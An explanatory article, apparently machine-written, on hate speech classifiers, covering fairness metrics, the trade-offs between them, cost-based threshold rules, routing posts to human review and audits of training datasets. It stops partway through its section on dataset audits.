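# Bias mitigation and quality assurance for automated hate speech detection

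## What hate speech classifiers do and the two ways they fail

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether text attacks or demeans people because of a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Social media platforms use classifiers to find and remove such posts, newspapers use them to manage comment sections, and researchers use them to measure abuse online. Platforms began relying on them much more heavily in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of human moderators, and still do. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, an article for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry (2026) describe automation as the new norm in how platforms govern speech.

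Classifiers make mistakes by acting against legitimate posts (over-blocking) and by leaving hateful posts in place (under-blocking). Both mistakes affect some social groups more than others, which researchers call bias. Bias mitigation means changing the data, the training or the decision rule to spread the errors more evenly across groups. Quality assurance in this field mostly means checking the labels that people attach to example posts, because a classifier can be no better than those labels.

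### One post, from text to action

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, list some of their classifier's mistakes. In one misclassified tweet, a user praises a film actor and adds, "As a gay man it's awesome to see an openly queer actor" in a lead role. The human labellers considered the tweet harmless, but the classifier did not, apparently because of the words "gay" and "queer".

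If somebody posts that sentence on a platform today, the classifier receives the text, often with no information about who wrote it or what it replies to. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, or several scores for categories such as hate and harassment. A higher score means that the text has more of the features the classifier associates with hateful posts. A score of 0.75 usually does not mean a 75% chance that the post is hateful. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that raw scores generally do not correspond to how common hate is, how severe it is, or how many people would agree about it.

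The system then compares the score with a threshold and treats the post as hateful if the score is higher. If the tweet scores 0.75, a system with a threshold of 0.7 flags it, but one with a threshold of 0.8 does not.

What happens to a flagged post is a further choice, and large platforms often give it to a separate piece of software. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a second system that deletes the post, demotes it (so that fewer people see it) or sends it to a human reviewer. This allows for more than one threshold. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, writing as the company's vice-president of integrity, said that Facebook set a high bar for automatic removal and used demotion or further review for posts it was less sure about. With a lower bar, he argued, the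 company would make more mistakes against people who describe their experiences of hate speech or condemn it. So the tweet about the actor might disappear at a score of 0.95, wait for a moderator at 0.75, sink in the feed at 0.6 and attract no action at 0.2. (These numbers are only illustrative. Platforms rarely publish the real ones.)

A small website may have no moderators to review flagged posts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Moderation* that operators with few resources can pick one threshold and delete everything that scores above it.

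Companies also change their thresholds. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). Raising the threshold this way should mean that Meta removes fewer legitimate posts but leaves more hateful ones up.

### Three kinds of system

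Early moderation software matched posts against lists of banned words, and users got round it by changing a letter. The first systems to do more than match words were classifiers trained on thousands of posts that people had labelled as hateful or not. Training adjusts a classifier's internal weights until its outputs fit those labels. Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted evidence, mainly on counts of words and short phrases. Later classifiers build on language models such as Google's BERT, which represent each word based on the words around it.

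Customers of a commercial moderation service send it text over the internet and get scores back. They choose the threshold and the action, but they cannot inspect the model or its training data. Hartmann and colleagues audited five such services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, including Perspective API, a free Google toxicity scorer that closes at the end of 2026. Only Amazon's service had a publicly disclosed model type.

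The third kind is a general language model, like those behind chatbots, that receives a written policy along with the post. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the streaming company Spotify, named this approach. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (November 2026) gives a typical example. Its prompt tells the model to act as a content moderation classifier, defines hate speech, offensive speech and normal speech in a few lines each, and requires exactly one of the three as the answer. A policy can also cover a single form of hate. For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), researchers gave eight models the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, with contemporary examples. Large platforms are also moving toward this approach. By March 2026, Meta was testing moderation tools built on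 language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

A platform that gives a language model its written policy can adapt quickly when the policy changes, because it edits a paragraph instead of relabelling a dataset and training a new model. But this method adds a new source of error. Palla and colleagues warn that small changes in layout, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs, can alter a model's answers. Even a well-drafted policy also leaves out some of what a moderator needs. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and so still needs deliberation and appeals.

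The three overlap. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested several language models that their developers had trained further for moderation. Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and returns the probability that a post violates it. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 labels a post safe or unsafe and gives a hazard category, while WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI, gives yes-or-no answers without a category. Comparing these systems requires converting their outputs to a common form, and the conversion may account for some of the measured difference between them.

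### Where the labels come from

Davidson and colleagues built their labelled dataset in the usual way. They took a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech, searched Twitter for them, and collected the timelines of 33,458 users who had used one, about 85 million tweets in all. From these they drew about 25,000 tweets containing a listed term. Paid online workers, given a definition and a paragraph of explanation, marked each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided. That left 24,802 labelled tweets, of which only about 5% were labelled hate speech and about three quarters offensive. The word list determines which posts are in the data, the definition determines what the workers look for, and the majority vote discards the labels of those who disagreed.

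Every system depends on human judgment. A trained classifier learns what counts as hate from labelled posts. Commercial services presumably do too, though their customers cannot see the labels. A language model with a written policy can start work without labelled posts of its own, but its operator still has to check whether it applies the policy as intended. Palla and colleagues say that this often means comparing its decisions with human labels or expert judgments. Meta's models also learn continuously from the decisions of the company's review teams. If labellers share a blind spot, a model trained on their labels tends to acquire it, and a test that uses the same labels will not reveal it.

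### Hate speech, offensive language and toxicity

"No Muslims allowed in this café" is hate speech because it excludes people for their religion. "That referee is a damn idiot" is offensive language, since it insults someone with a swear word but doesn't attack a group characteristic. Toxic comments are a broader category, usually defined as rude or disrespectful comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. The category includes both of these examples, as well as "Nobody cares what you think, just leave", which contains no slur or swear word. A toxicity classifier may therefore correctly give the referee comment a high score, but a platform that uses the score to enforce a hate speech rule will then punish the commenter for swearing.

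Hate speech has no universally agreed definition, as the United Nations acknowledges in *Understanding hate speech*. Its working definition covers any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of religion, ethnicity, gender "or other identity factor". National laws also differ. The United States protects most such speech under the First Amendment, while Britain, Canada and France prohibit some of it.

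Platforms write their own rules. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy prohibits direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, based on a fixed list of characteristics that includes caste and serious disease. It allows allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation, on the grounds that they occur in political and religious debate. A post calling gay people mentally ill therefore seems to meet the UN's definition but not violate Meta's policy. If a classifier does not flag such a post, whether that counts as an error depends on which definition the auditor uses.

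Researchers also define hate speech differently, and people apply even a single definition inconsistently. Davidson and colleagues found that their workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as only offensive.

### Counting the errors

Once there is a definition, a set of labels and a threshold, every post is a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative, where "positive" means flagged.

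| | Label: hateful | Label: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| **System flags the post** | True positive: hate caught | False positive: over-blocking |
| **System does not flag it** | False negative: under-blocking | True negative: legitimate post left alone |

Three rates summarise the table. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the system flags, and the false negative rate is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of non-hateful posts that the system flags. Precision and the false positive rate both depend on how many posts are wrongly flagged, but they have different denominators, so the same system can score well on one and poorly on the other.

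Davidson and colleagues' classifier had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.90 averaged over all three of their categories, but only 0.44 and 0.61 for the hate category. In a batch of 1,000 of their tweets, about 50 would be hateful. The classifier would catch roughly 31 of those, miss 19, and wrongly flag about 39 of the other 950. That is a false positive rate of only 4%, yet more than half of the flagged tweets would not be hateful. These figures may overstate the classifier's performance, because the team trained the final model on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets. Kayyali advises campaigners to ask which measure a company means when it calls its classifier "99% accurate", since it could be any of several.

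The table also relies on the labels, which are sometimes wrong. One tweet in the dataset read "Why no boycott of racist 'redskins'?", a complaint about the name of an American football team. The workers labelled it as hate speech, probably because they skimmed it and noticed the slur. The classifier labelled it as offensive, so it counts as a false negative, a hateful post missed, although the tweet's author was objecting to racism.

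### Harm to speakers and harm to targets

A biased classifier can harm two groups. It harms the speaker group, the group the author belongs to, when it flags members' dialect or the way they describe themselves, as with the gay man writing about the actor. The best-known case among dialects is African American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Many of the tweets that Davidson and colleagues' classifier wrongly labeled hateful quoted rap lyrics or used slurs casually, as some people do every day.

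The target group is the group a post is about, and its members are harmed when the system misses hate against them. The same classifier was good at catching anti-Black racism and homophobia, which were common in its data, but worse at catching rarer kinds of hate, such as hostility to Chinese people. Measuring harm to targets requires identifying the target group, which is often possible from the text, while measuring harm to speakers requires knowing or guessing who wrote the post.

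One system can do both to the same people. In their audit of commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues found that the services over-blocked content related to LGBTQIA+ people while missing implicit hate against them. Three types of post account for much of the trouble:

- Counter-speech answers or condemns hate, often by repeating it. "He told my neighbour to go back to her own country. Shame on him" is an example.
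- A reclaimed slur is a slur used without hostility by members of the group it once attacked, as in "Happy Pride from your favourite queer".
- Implicit hate speech works through stereotype, irony or code, without slurs. "Lock up your bikes, the refugees are moving in" contains no rude word at all.

Meta allows counter-speech and the self-referential use of slurs when the speaker's intention is clear, but warns that it may remove the post when it is not. That rule is sensible for a person who can look at the author's profile and the rest of the thread, but it is much harder to apply to a single line of text. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and moderation systems, plus one older service, on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. No system's results reliably matched the community members'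 labels. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

Both kinds of error often have the same cause. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services frequently relied on identity terms, such as "black", to predict hate speech. Such a system gives high scores to posts in which people name their own group and low scores to polite insults against that group. Moving the threshold cannot fix both errors at once, because raising it lets through the Pride greeting but also more of the remarks about refugees and bikes.

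Rewriting the policy can have the same problem. When Chance and Chang added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, as they had hoped, but it also fell by 0.06 for the derogatory posts.

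## Fairness measures, base rates and the choice of threshold

Hateful posts are rare on most platforms, so even a good classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose that 0.7% of posts are hateful, a plausible figure for a large platform, and that a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Out of 1,000,000 posts, 7,000 are hateful, and the classifier flags 6,300 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 993,000, or 19,860 legitimate posts, so only about 24% of the posts it flags are hateful.

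The general formula is:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Prevalence, which statisticians call the base rate, can greatly change precision even when the classifier stays the same. This classifier would have a precision of 98% on a test set in which half the posts are hateful, but 70% on one with 5% hateful posts, as in Davidson and colleagues' dataset. To reach 90% precision at a prevalence of 0.7% without losing any recall, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate to 0.07%, or about one legitimate post in 1,400. A platform can therefore learn very little about the precision of its own flags from a test set rich in hate.

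### What equal treatment could mean

Fairness measures compare rates such as the false positive rate between groups. A group can be a target group (such as all posts that mention Muslims) or a speaker group (such as all posts in African American English). The simplest criterion is equal false positive rates, so that a legitimate post has the same chance of removal whichever group it belongs to.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a stricter condition, equalised odds, which requires the false positive rate and the recall to be the same in every group. They also defined a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the favourable outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. In moderation, equal opportunity means equal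 false positive rates if the favourable outcome is that a speaker's legitimate post stays up, and equal recall if it is that a hateful post comes down for the sake of the people it targets.

Calibration by group requires that, for example, 30% of the posts with a score of 0.3 are hateful in each group. Otherwise a moderator has a reason to treat two posts with the same score differently depending on their group. A related condition, predictive parity, requires flags to have the same precision in every group. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores do not guarantee predictive parity, because the scores above the threshold can be distributed differently in each group.

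Another fairness condition, demographic parity, requires a system to flag the same share of posts in every group. Hardt and colleagues reject this condition because even a perfect classifier would usually violate it. If 4% of the posts about one group and 1% of the posts about another are hateful, a perfect classifier flags 4% of the first set and 1% of the second.

### Why the definitions conflict

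Prevalence differs between groups because people attack some groups more than others. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers label 1.8 million online comments. The workers judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 14% of those referring to women, 21% to transgender people and 28% to gay or lesbian people.

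A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% for every group satisfies equalised odds. Suppose there are 100,000 posts about each of two groups, and that 1% of the posts about group A and 4% of those about group B are hateful.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 800 | 3,200 |
| Legitimate posts flagged | 990 | 960 |
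| Precision | 45% | 77% |

A flag on a post about group A is more likely to be wrong than right, while about three quarters of the flags on posts about group B are correct. The developers could equalise precision instead. If recall stays at 80%, they would need a false positive rate of about 0.24% for group A to raise its precision to 77%. But then a legitimate post about group B would be four times as likely to be removed as one about group A.

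Chouldechova proved that this is unavoidable by rearranging the precision formula:

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − precision) / precision × recall

If precision and recall are the same in two groups but prevalence is not, the false positive rates must differ. A similar conflict arose over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company behind it, Northpointe, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, so a program with equally accurate ratings had to have unequal error rates.

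Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, for the same average score for negative cases (here, legitimate posts) in both groups, and for the same average score for positive cases (hateful posts) in both groups. A short calculation shows the problem. Let p be a group's prevalence, x the average score of its legitimate posts and y the average score of its hateful ones. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the prevalence, so (1 − p)x + py = p. It follows that

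x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

If hateful posts about both groups have an average score of 0.6, legitimate posts must average about 0.004 in group A and 0.017 in group B. Legitimate posts about group B, which is attacked more often, therefore get higher scores through no fault of their authors.

The theorem's only two exceptions are perfect prediction, where y is 1 and x is 0 in both groups, and equal prevalence. Chouldechova's formula also allows for a classifier that never flags a legitimate post. Such a classifier could miss half the hate against each group and still have equal precision, recall and false positive rates. None of these three cases is likely in moderation. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect prediction or equal prevalence. Their proof doesn't depend on the method of scoring, so it applies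 equally to human moderators, language models with a written policy and trained classifiers.

It is less clear how much this matters when hate is rare. Prevalences of 1% and 4% are fairly close in absolute terms, and the false positive rates in the example differ by less than one percentage point. But on a platform with millions of posts a day, that difference still affects thousands of people, and the gap in precision is large.

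Hardt and colleagues partly address this by setting a different threshold for each group. A platform could raise its threshold for posts that mention gay people until their false positive rate matches that of other posts. Equalised odds may also require some randomness in the decisions. This approach is difficult for speaker groups, since the platform would have to know or guess each author's race. Separate thresholds also mean that two posts with the same probability of being hateful can be treated differently because of the group they mention, which calibration was supposed to prevent.

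### Measures made for toxicity classifiers

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, lists two fairness measures designed for toxicity classifiers, which Dixon and colleagues introduced alongside a 2018 experiment in reducing bias. The false positive equality difference adds up the gaps between a system's overall false positive rate and its rate on posts with each identity term. The false negative equality difference does the same for toxic posts that the system misses. Both require a threshold, which is awkward for a commercial service whose customers choose their own.

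AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It does not depend on prevalence, because it compares one toxic post with one harmless post at a time. A value of 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two kinds perfectly, and random scores would give 0.5.

An AUC for the whole test set can hide a problem with one group. Computing it only on posts about that group does not solve this, because a classifier might rank those posts perfectly among themselves and still score all of them too high. Dixon and colleagues therefore proposed pinned AUC. To compute it for the word "gay", a tester mixes the comments that contain the word with an equal number of comments from the whole test set and calculates the AUC of the mixture.

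The team that introduced pinned AUC soon gave it up. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) took a balanced set of artificial comments and deleted half of the non-toxic ones that contained "gay". Pinned AUC for the word rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The classifier, an early version of Perspective API, had not changed, so the rise wrongly suggested that it was less biased. Pinned AUC is a weighted average of several comparisons, and the weights depend on how many toxic and non-toxic comments each group has. In real data, those proportions nearly always differ between groups.

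They instead reported the comparisons separately. Each comparison uses posts that mention the group (the subgroup), and two also use the rest of the data (the background).

| Measure | Toxic posts from | Harmless posts from | What a low value reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The system confuses toxic and harmless posts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Harmless posts about the group score too high, so over-blocking is likely |
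| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Toxic posts about the group score too low, so under-blocking is likely |

The first version of Perspective's toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.0 on artificial sentences with the word "homosexual", but a BPSN AUC of only 0.43. It separated toxic from harmless sentences well when both contained the word. But a harmless sentence with the word scored higher, more often than not, than a toxic sentence without it, so any single threshold that caught most toxic posts would also have removed many harmless ones about gay people.

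These measures change only when a shift in scores is large enough to put posts in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap to detect smaller shifts. It compares harmless posts about the group with other harmless posts (or toxic with toxic) and is zero when neither tends to score higher. For "queer", the BPSN AUC looked fine at 0.99, but the gap for harmless sentences was 0.28 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5. Harmless sentences with the word tended to score higher than other harmless sentences but lower than toxic ones. Even the full set of measures misses some differences, such as when one group's scores are more spread out but have the same average, and harmless and toxic scores do not overlap.

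A bigger limitation for platforms is that AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all legitimate posts. At a prevalence of 0.7%, only thresholds with a very low false positive rate are practical, and two classifiers with the same AUC can perform quite differently at those thresholds. AUC measures are useful for comparing models, but a platform that wants to know how its own users are affected still needs the error rates for each group at the threshold it uses.

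### Swapping the identity term

Comparing rates between groups cannot show why they differ. Posts about gay people might get high scores because of the word "gay", or because more of them contain insults. A more direct test is to change only that word and compare the scores. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of a toxicity model that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%.

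The gap is the average absolute change in score when the identity term in each comment that contains one is swapped for others from a list of 50. A model passes if no swap changes the score by more than a small tolerance. The method is cheap because testers can calculate the gap without labelling the comments.

The swap test assumes that the original and the swapped sentence should score alike, but sometimes they shouldn't. "That's so gay" is a common insult, while "That's so straight" is not. Some stereotypes also attach to only one group, so a remark that demeans Jewish people may be meaningless about Canadians. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores in such cases can harm the more vulnerable group, since a model might meet the requirement by giving the insult a lower score. They expected the problem to be less common in non-toxic comments and concentrated their analysis on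 those, which means that it still depends on toxicity labels.

The method also covers only what a word swap can change. Changing "Christians" to "Jews" in "Christians go to church" does not produce a sensible sentence. A post in AAE or a coded insult may contain no identity term to swap. A small gap does not show that a classifier detects hate speech well, since one that gave every post a score of 0.5 would have no gap. Garg and colleagues note that a model can satisfy equalised odds and fail the swap test, or the reverse, so an auditor has reason to use both.

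### A rule for setting the threshold

A fair classifier still needs a threshold, and decision theory has a simple rule for choosing one. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a legitimate post, C_FN the cost of leaving a hateful post up, and p the probability that a particular post is hateful. If the platform blocks the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which is the case when

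p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is a special case of a rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If a platform considers wrongly removing a post four times as bad as missing a hateful one, its threshold is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. A post with a 60% probability of being hateful stays up, because removing it has an expected loss of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If the platform instead considers missing a hateful post three times as bad as wrongly removing one, the threshold falls to 0.25, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) calculates for the same ratio.

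The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold implies a weighting of errors. A platform that blocks only above a 90% probability is acting as if one wrongful removal were as bad as nine missed hateful posts, even if nobody there made that judgment. Some platforms may prefer not to weigh the two errors against each other. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggests requiring automated decisions to be at least as precise as human moderators and then catching as much as possible. This still implies a weighting, but one set by the moderators' precision rather than chosen by the platform.

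All this requires p to be a real probability, and raw classifier scores usually aren't. One common reason is that developers train on data with a much higher proportion of hateful posts than the platform has. Elkan gives a correction, which assumes that the training data and the platform differ only in this proportion. If half the training data was hateful, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a post is hateful. If only 0.7% of the platform's posts are hateful, the correction multiplies these odds by 0.007/0.993, which lowers the probability to about 6%. A platform with a threshold of 0.8 would block the post on the uncorrected score but should leave it up.

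Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, tried to measure how bad social media users consider each type of error. Participants saw tweets with a fictional platform's decisions and rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each decision. Among the 68 people who used the team's preferred rating scale, missed hate scored −28.08 and wrongful flags −16.69. Weighting the errors by these scores would give a threshold of 0.37, so the platform would block quite readily. Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished, but participants rated missed hate as worse than wrongful flags on both of the scales used.

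The participants also gave positive ratings to correct decisions, 36.32 for leaving a legitimate post up and 18.15 for catching a hateful one. If the platform counts these too, the threshold depends on the difference between the ratings for right and wrong decisions, which is 53.01 for legitimate posts and 46.23 for hateful ones. The threshold then rises to 0.53. Elkan warns that it is easy to make the mistake of measuring some losses from one baseline and some from another. In this survey, counting correct decisions makes removing a legitimate post worse than missing a hateful one, which reverses the ranking based on errors alone.

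### Sending uncertain posts to people

A platform with moderators can also send posts to human review. Let C_R be the cost of one review, and suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. The platform should leave a post up if p × C_FN is less than C_R, block it if (1 − p) × C_FP is less than C_R, and otherwise send it to a moderator. If over-blocking costs 4, under-blocking 1 and review 0.2, posts with a probability below 0.2 stay up, those above 0.95 are blocked, and moderators review the rest. The post with a 60% probability, which stayed up under the single threshold, now goes to a moderator.

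*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) proves the same rule for medical decisions and shows that the band disappears if the review cost is too high. Here, it disappears at a review cost of 0.8. An operator without trustworthy probabilities can still estimate a break-even cost from the system's overall error rates, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does.

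Moderators can review only a limited number of posts. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the platform should give them the posts with probabilities closest to 0.5, according to *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026). The common practice is instead to review the highest scores first. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compared the two approaches with simulated moderators and found that reviewing the comments the model was least sure about worked better across a range of models and review capacities.

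When hate speech is rare, catching more of it quickly increases the number of posts moderators must review. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter, estimated that moderators could catch 60% of hateful tweets by reviewing 1% of all tweets. To catch 76%, they would have to review 10%.

An unreliable classifier can also make the band so wide that automation becomes pointless. Lammerts and colleagues applied the penalties from their survey to three classifiers, counting only those for errors and human review. On familiar data, the best policy was to send between 20% and 32% of posts to people. On tweets from a similar dataset that the classifiers had not trained on, the best policy was to send at least 98%. The team had adjusted two of the three models to make their confidence scores more accurate, but the models still made confident mistakes on the new data.

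### Which error is worse

Meta's leadership, first Rosen and then Zuckerberg, has argued for weighting over-blocking more heavily, at least for automatic removal. Lammerts and colleagues appeal to the Blackstone principle from criminal law, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hartmann and colleagues describe how wrongful removals also cause harm beyond the single post, by silencing people, preventing counter-speech and leading people to censor themselves or withdraw. Because classifiers often misread reclaimed slurs and dialect, much of this harm falls on the groups that hate speech rules are meant to protect.

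Legitimate posts outnumber hateful ones by more than 100 to 1, so even a small false positive rate affects many people. This is a weaker argument for the same side, because the cost rule already accounts for the imbalance through p, and raising C_FP for the same reason would count it twice.

One argument for weighting under-blocking more heavily is the harm hate speech does to its targets. Hartmann and colleagues treat it as an act of discrimination that denies people equal opportunities and rights, and they cite exclusion and violence among its effects. Hate speech also suppresses speech, because people under attack stop posting or leave the platform. A platform therefore can't protect free expression just by removing less. A hateful post can also reach every member of the targeted group who uses the platform, whereas a wrongful removal mainly hurts the author and the readers who would have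 liked the post. Governments that prohibit some hate speech tend to treat under-blocking as the more serious error, as does the European Union, whose code of conduct asks large platforms to moderate hate speech and report on their progress. Respondents to Lammerts and colleagues' survey did too, judging only by their ratings of the errors.

Hartmann and colleagues call moderation a problem with difficult trade-offs and ask providers for better guidance on thresholds, but they do not say which error is worse. The disagreement may come partly from looking for one answer for all posts. A missed threat against a local mosque is worse than a missed sneer, and deleting a post is worse for its author than showing it to fewer people. Elkan makes a similar point about credit cards, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. Facebook's practice of demoting posts when it is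 too unsure to delete them fits this view. A platform could also act sooner on posts that are spreading fast, but it would still have to decide how bad each mistake is.

### What the formulas take as given

The cost rule requires separate estimates of the costs. Lammerts and colleagues got theirs by asking users, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the harm to moderators who read hateful posts all day. A company might care more about wages and advertisers, and members of a targeted group might give quite different ratings from a general sample. The mathematics also doesn't determine which fairness condition to give up when they conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

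The formulas also require knowing which posts are hateful, which depends on the definition. A broader definition raises the prevalence of hate speech and therefore the precision of the same flags. The fairness measures also depend on the labels, and Borkan and colleagues admit that their assumption of reliable labels does not always hold. Suppose that annotators wrongly mark 5% of the legitimate posts in AAE as hateful, and that a classifier learns to reproduce their labels exactly. Measured against those labels, the classifier has a false positive rate of zero for every group and satisfies equalised odds, but it would still remove 5% of the legitimate posts in AAE.

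## Audits of training data: who and what gets labelled hateful

Auditors can look for errors like these in the dataset before anyone trains a classifier on it. They check how its creators chose the posts, who wrote them, and which words and dialects tend to get which labels. The best-known audits appeared in 2019 and examined Twitter datasets from 2016 to 2018, so their results come from old data and classifiers.

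### How posts get into a dataset

The simplest way to choose posts for labelling is at random, but annotators then spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Founta and colleagues, who built a large Twitter dataset in 2018, estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, or 1 to 30 in every 1,000. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined six datasets of abusive language (hate speech and other insults) and found that none was built by random sampling alone.

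Most researchers deliberately look for abuse when they collect training data. Waseem and Hovy, whose 2016 dataset became the most widely used in the field, searched Twitter for 17 terms likely to turn up abuse and labelled a sample of the results as racist, sexist or neither. A dataset of Wikipedia comments includes extra posts by users whom the site had blocked for personal attacks. Another team collected comments from Facebook pages on contentious topics. Founta and colleagues began with a random sample, then added tweets that had a negative tone and contained an offensive word.

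These shortcuts can all lead a classifier to learn misleading associations. A keyword search links the hateful label to the search terms and to the topics people were arguing about when they used them. Collecting posts from known abusers links the label to those people's favourite subjects and phrases. Random sampling avoids both problems but yields few hateful examples, most of which may be explicit. In the three datasets closest to random, between 65% and 77% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with 33% to 51% in the three built around keywords or topics. Wiegand and colleagues could not tell whether this is because most online abuse is explicit or because annotators notice explicit abuse more easily.

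### False cues

In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the ten words most strongly associated with abuse include "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". Many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and the dataset has few harmless tweets about sport to balance them. In the Founta dataset, whose sampling was closer to random, the top ten are nearly all swear words, slurs and insults.

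Wiegand and colleagues tested what a classifier learns from this by training one on the Waseem and Hovy dataset and giving it 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It labelled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were. They also measured how much the classifier's published performance depended on such words, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. (The F1 scores in this section are averages over the categories, with a maximum of 100.) Removing 25 topic words from the data lowered the score from 80.5 to 74.7. Removing the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

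Some false cues are themselves prejudices. In one of the other datasets, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse, because antisemitic posts often claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of that dataset's posts containing the word "Jew" were abusive. In the Facebook dataset, common Arabic first names were associated with abuse, so a classifier trained on it may give a higher abuse score to a post that merely mentions a colleague called Nahid.

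Testing a classifier on held-out posts from the same dataset will not reveal false cues, because those posts contain them too, but testing it on a different dataset often will. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 80.5 on its own dataset but only between 53 and 62 on the other five. One trained on the Wikipedia comments did much better, falling only from 88.2 to 85.8 when tested on the Founta tweets. Wiegand and colleagues attribute the difference largely to sampling. But the Wikipedia and Founta datasets also contain mostly explicit abuse, which uses much the same vocabulary everywhere, so some of the advantage may come from posts that are easier to classify.

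### When a few people write most of the hate

Researchers using the Waseem and Hovy dataset overlooked another of its flaws for some time. Wiegand and colleagues found that two authors wrote more than 70% of its sexist tweets and a single author wrote 99% of its racist ones. A classifier can therefore do well on this data by learning the writing styles of three people.

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) showed how much this can inflate published results. They calculated that a program that could recognise only the most prolific sexist author and the most prolific racist author would have an F1 score of 87 on this dataset. They then reran the original code for two systems with reported scores of 93 and 94.

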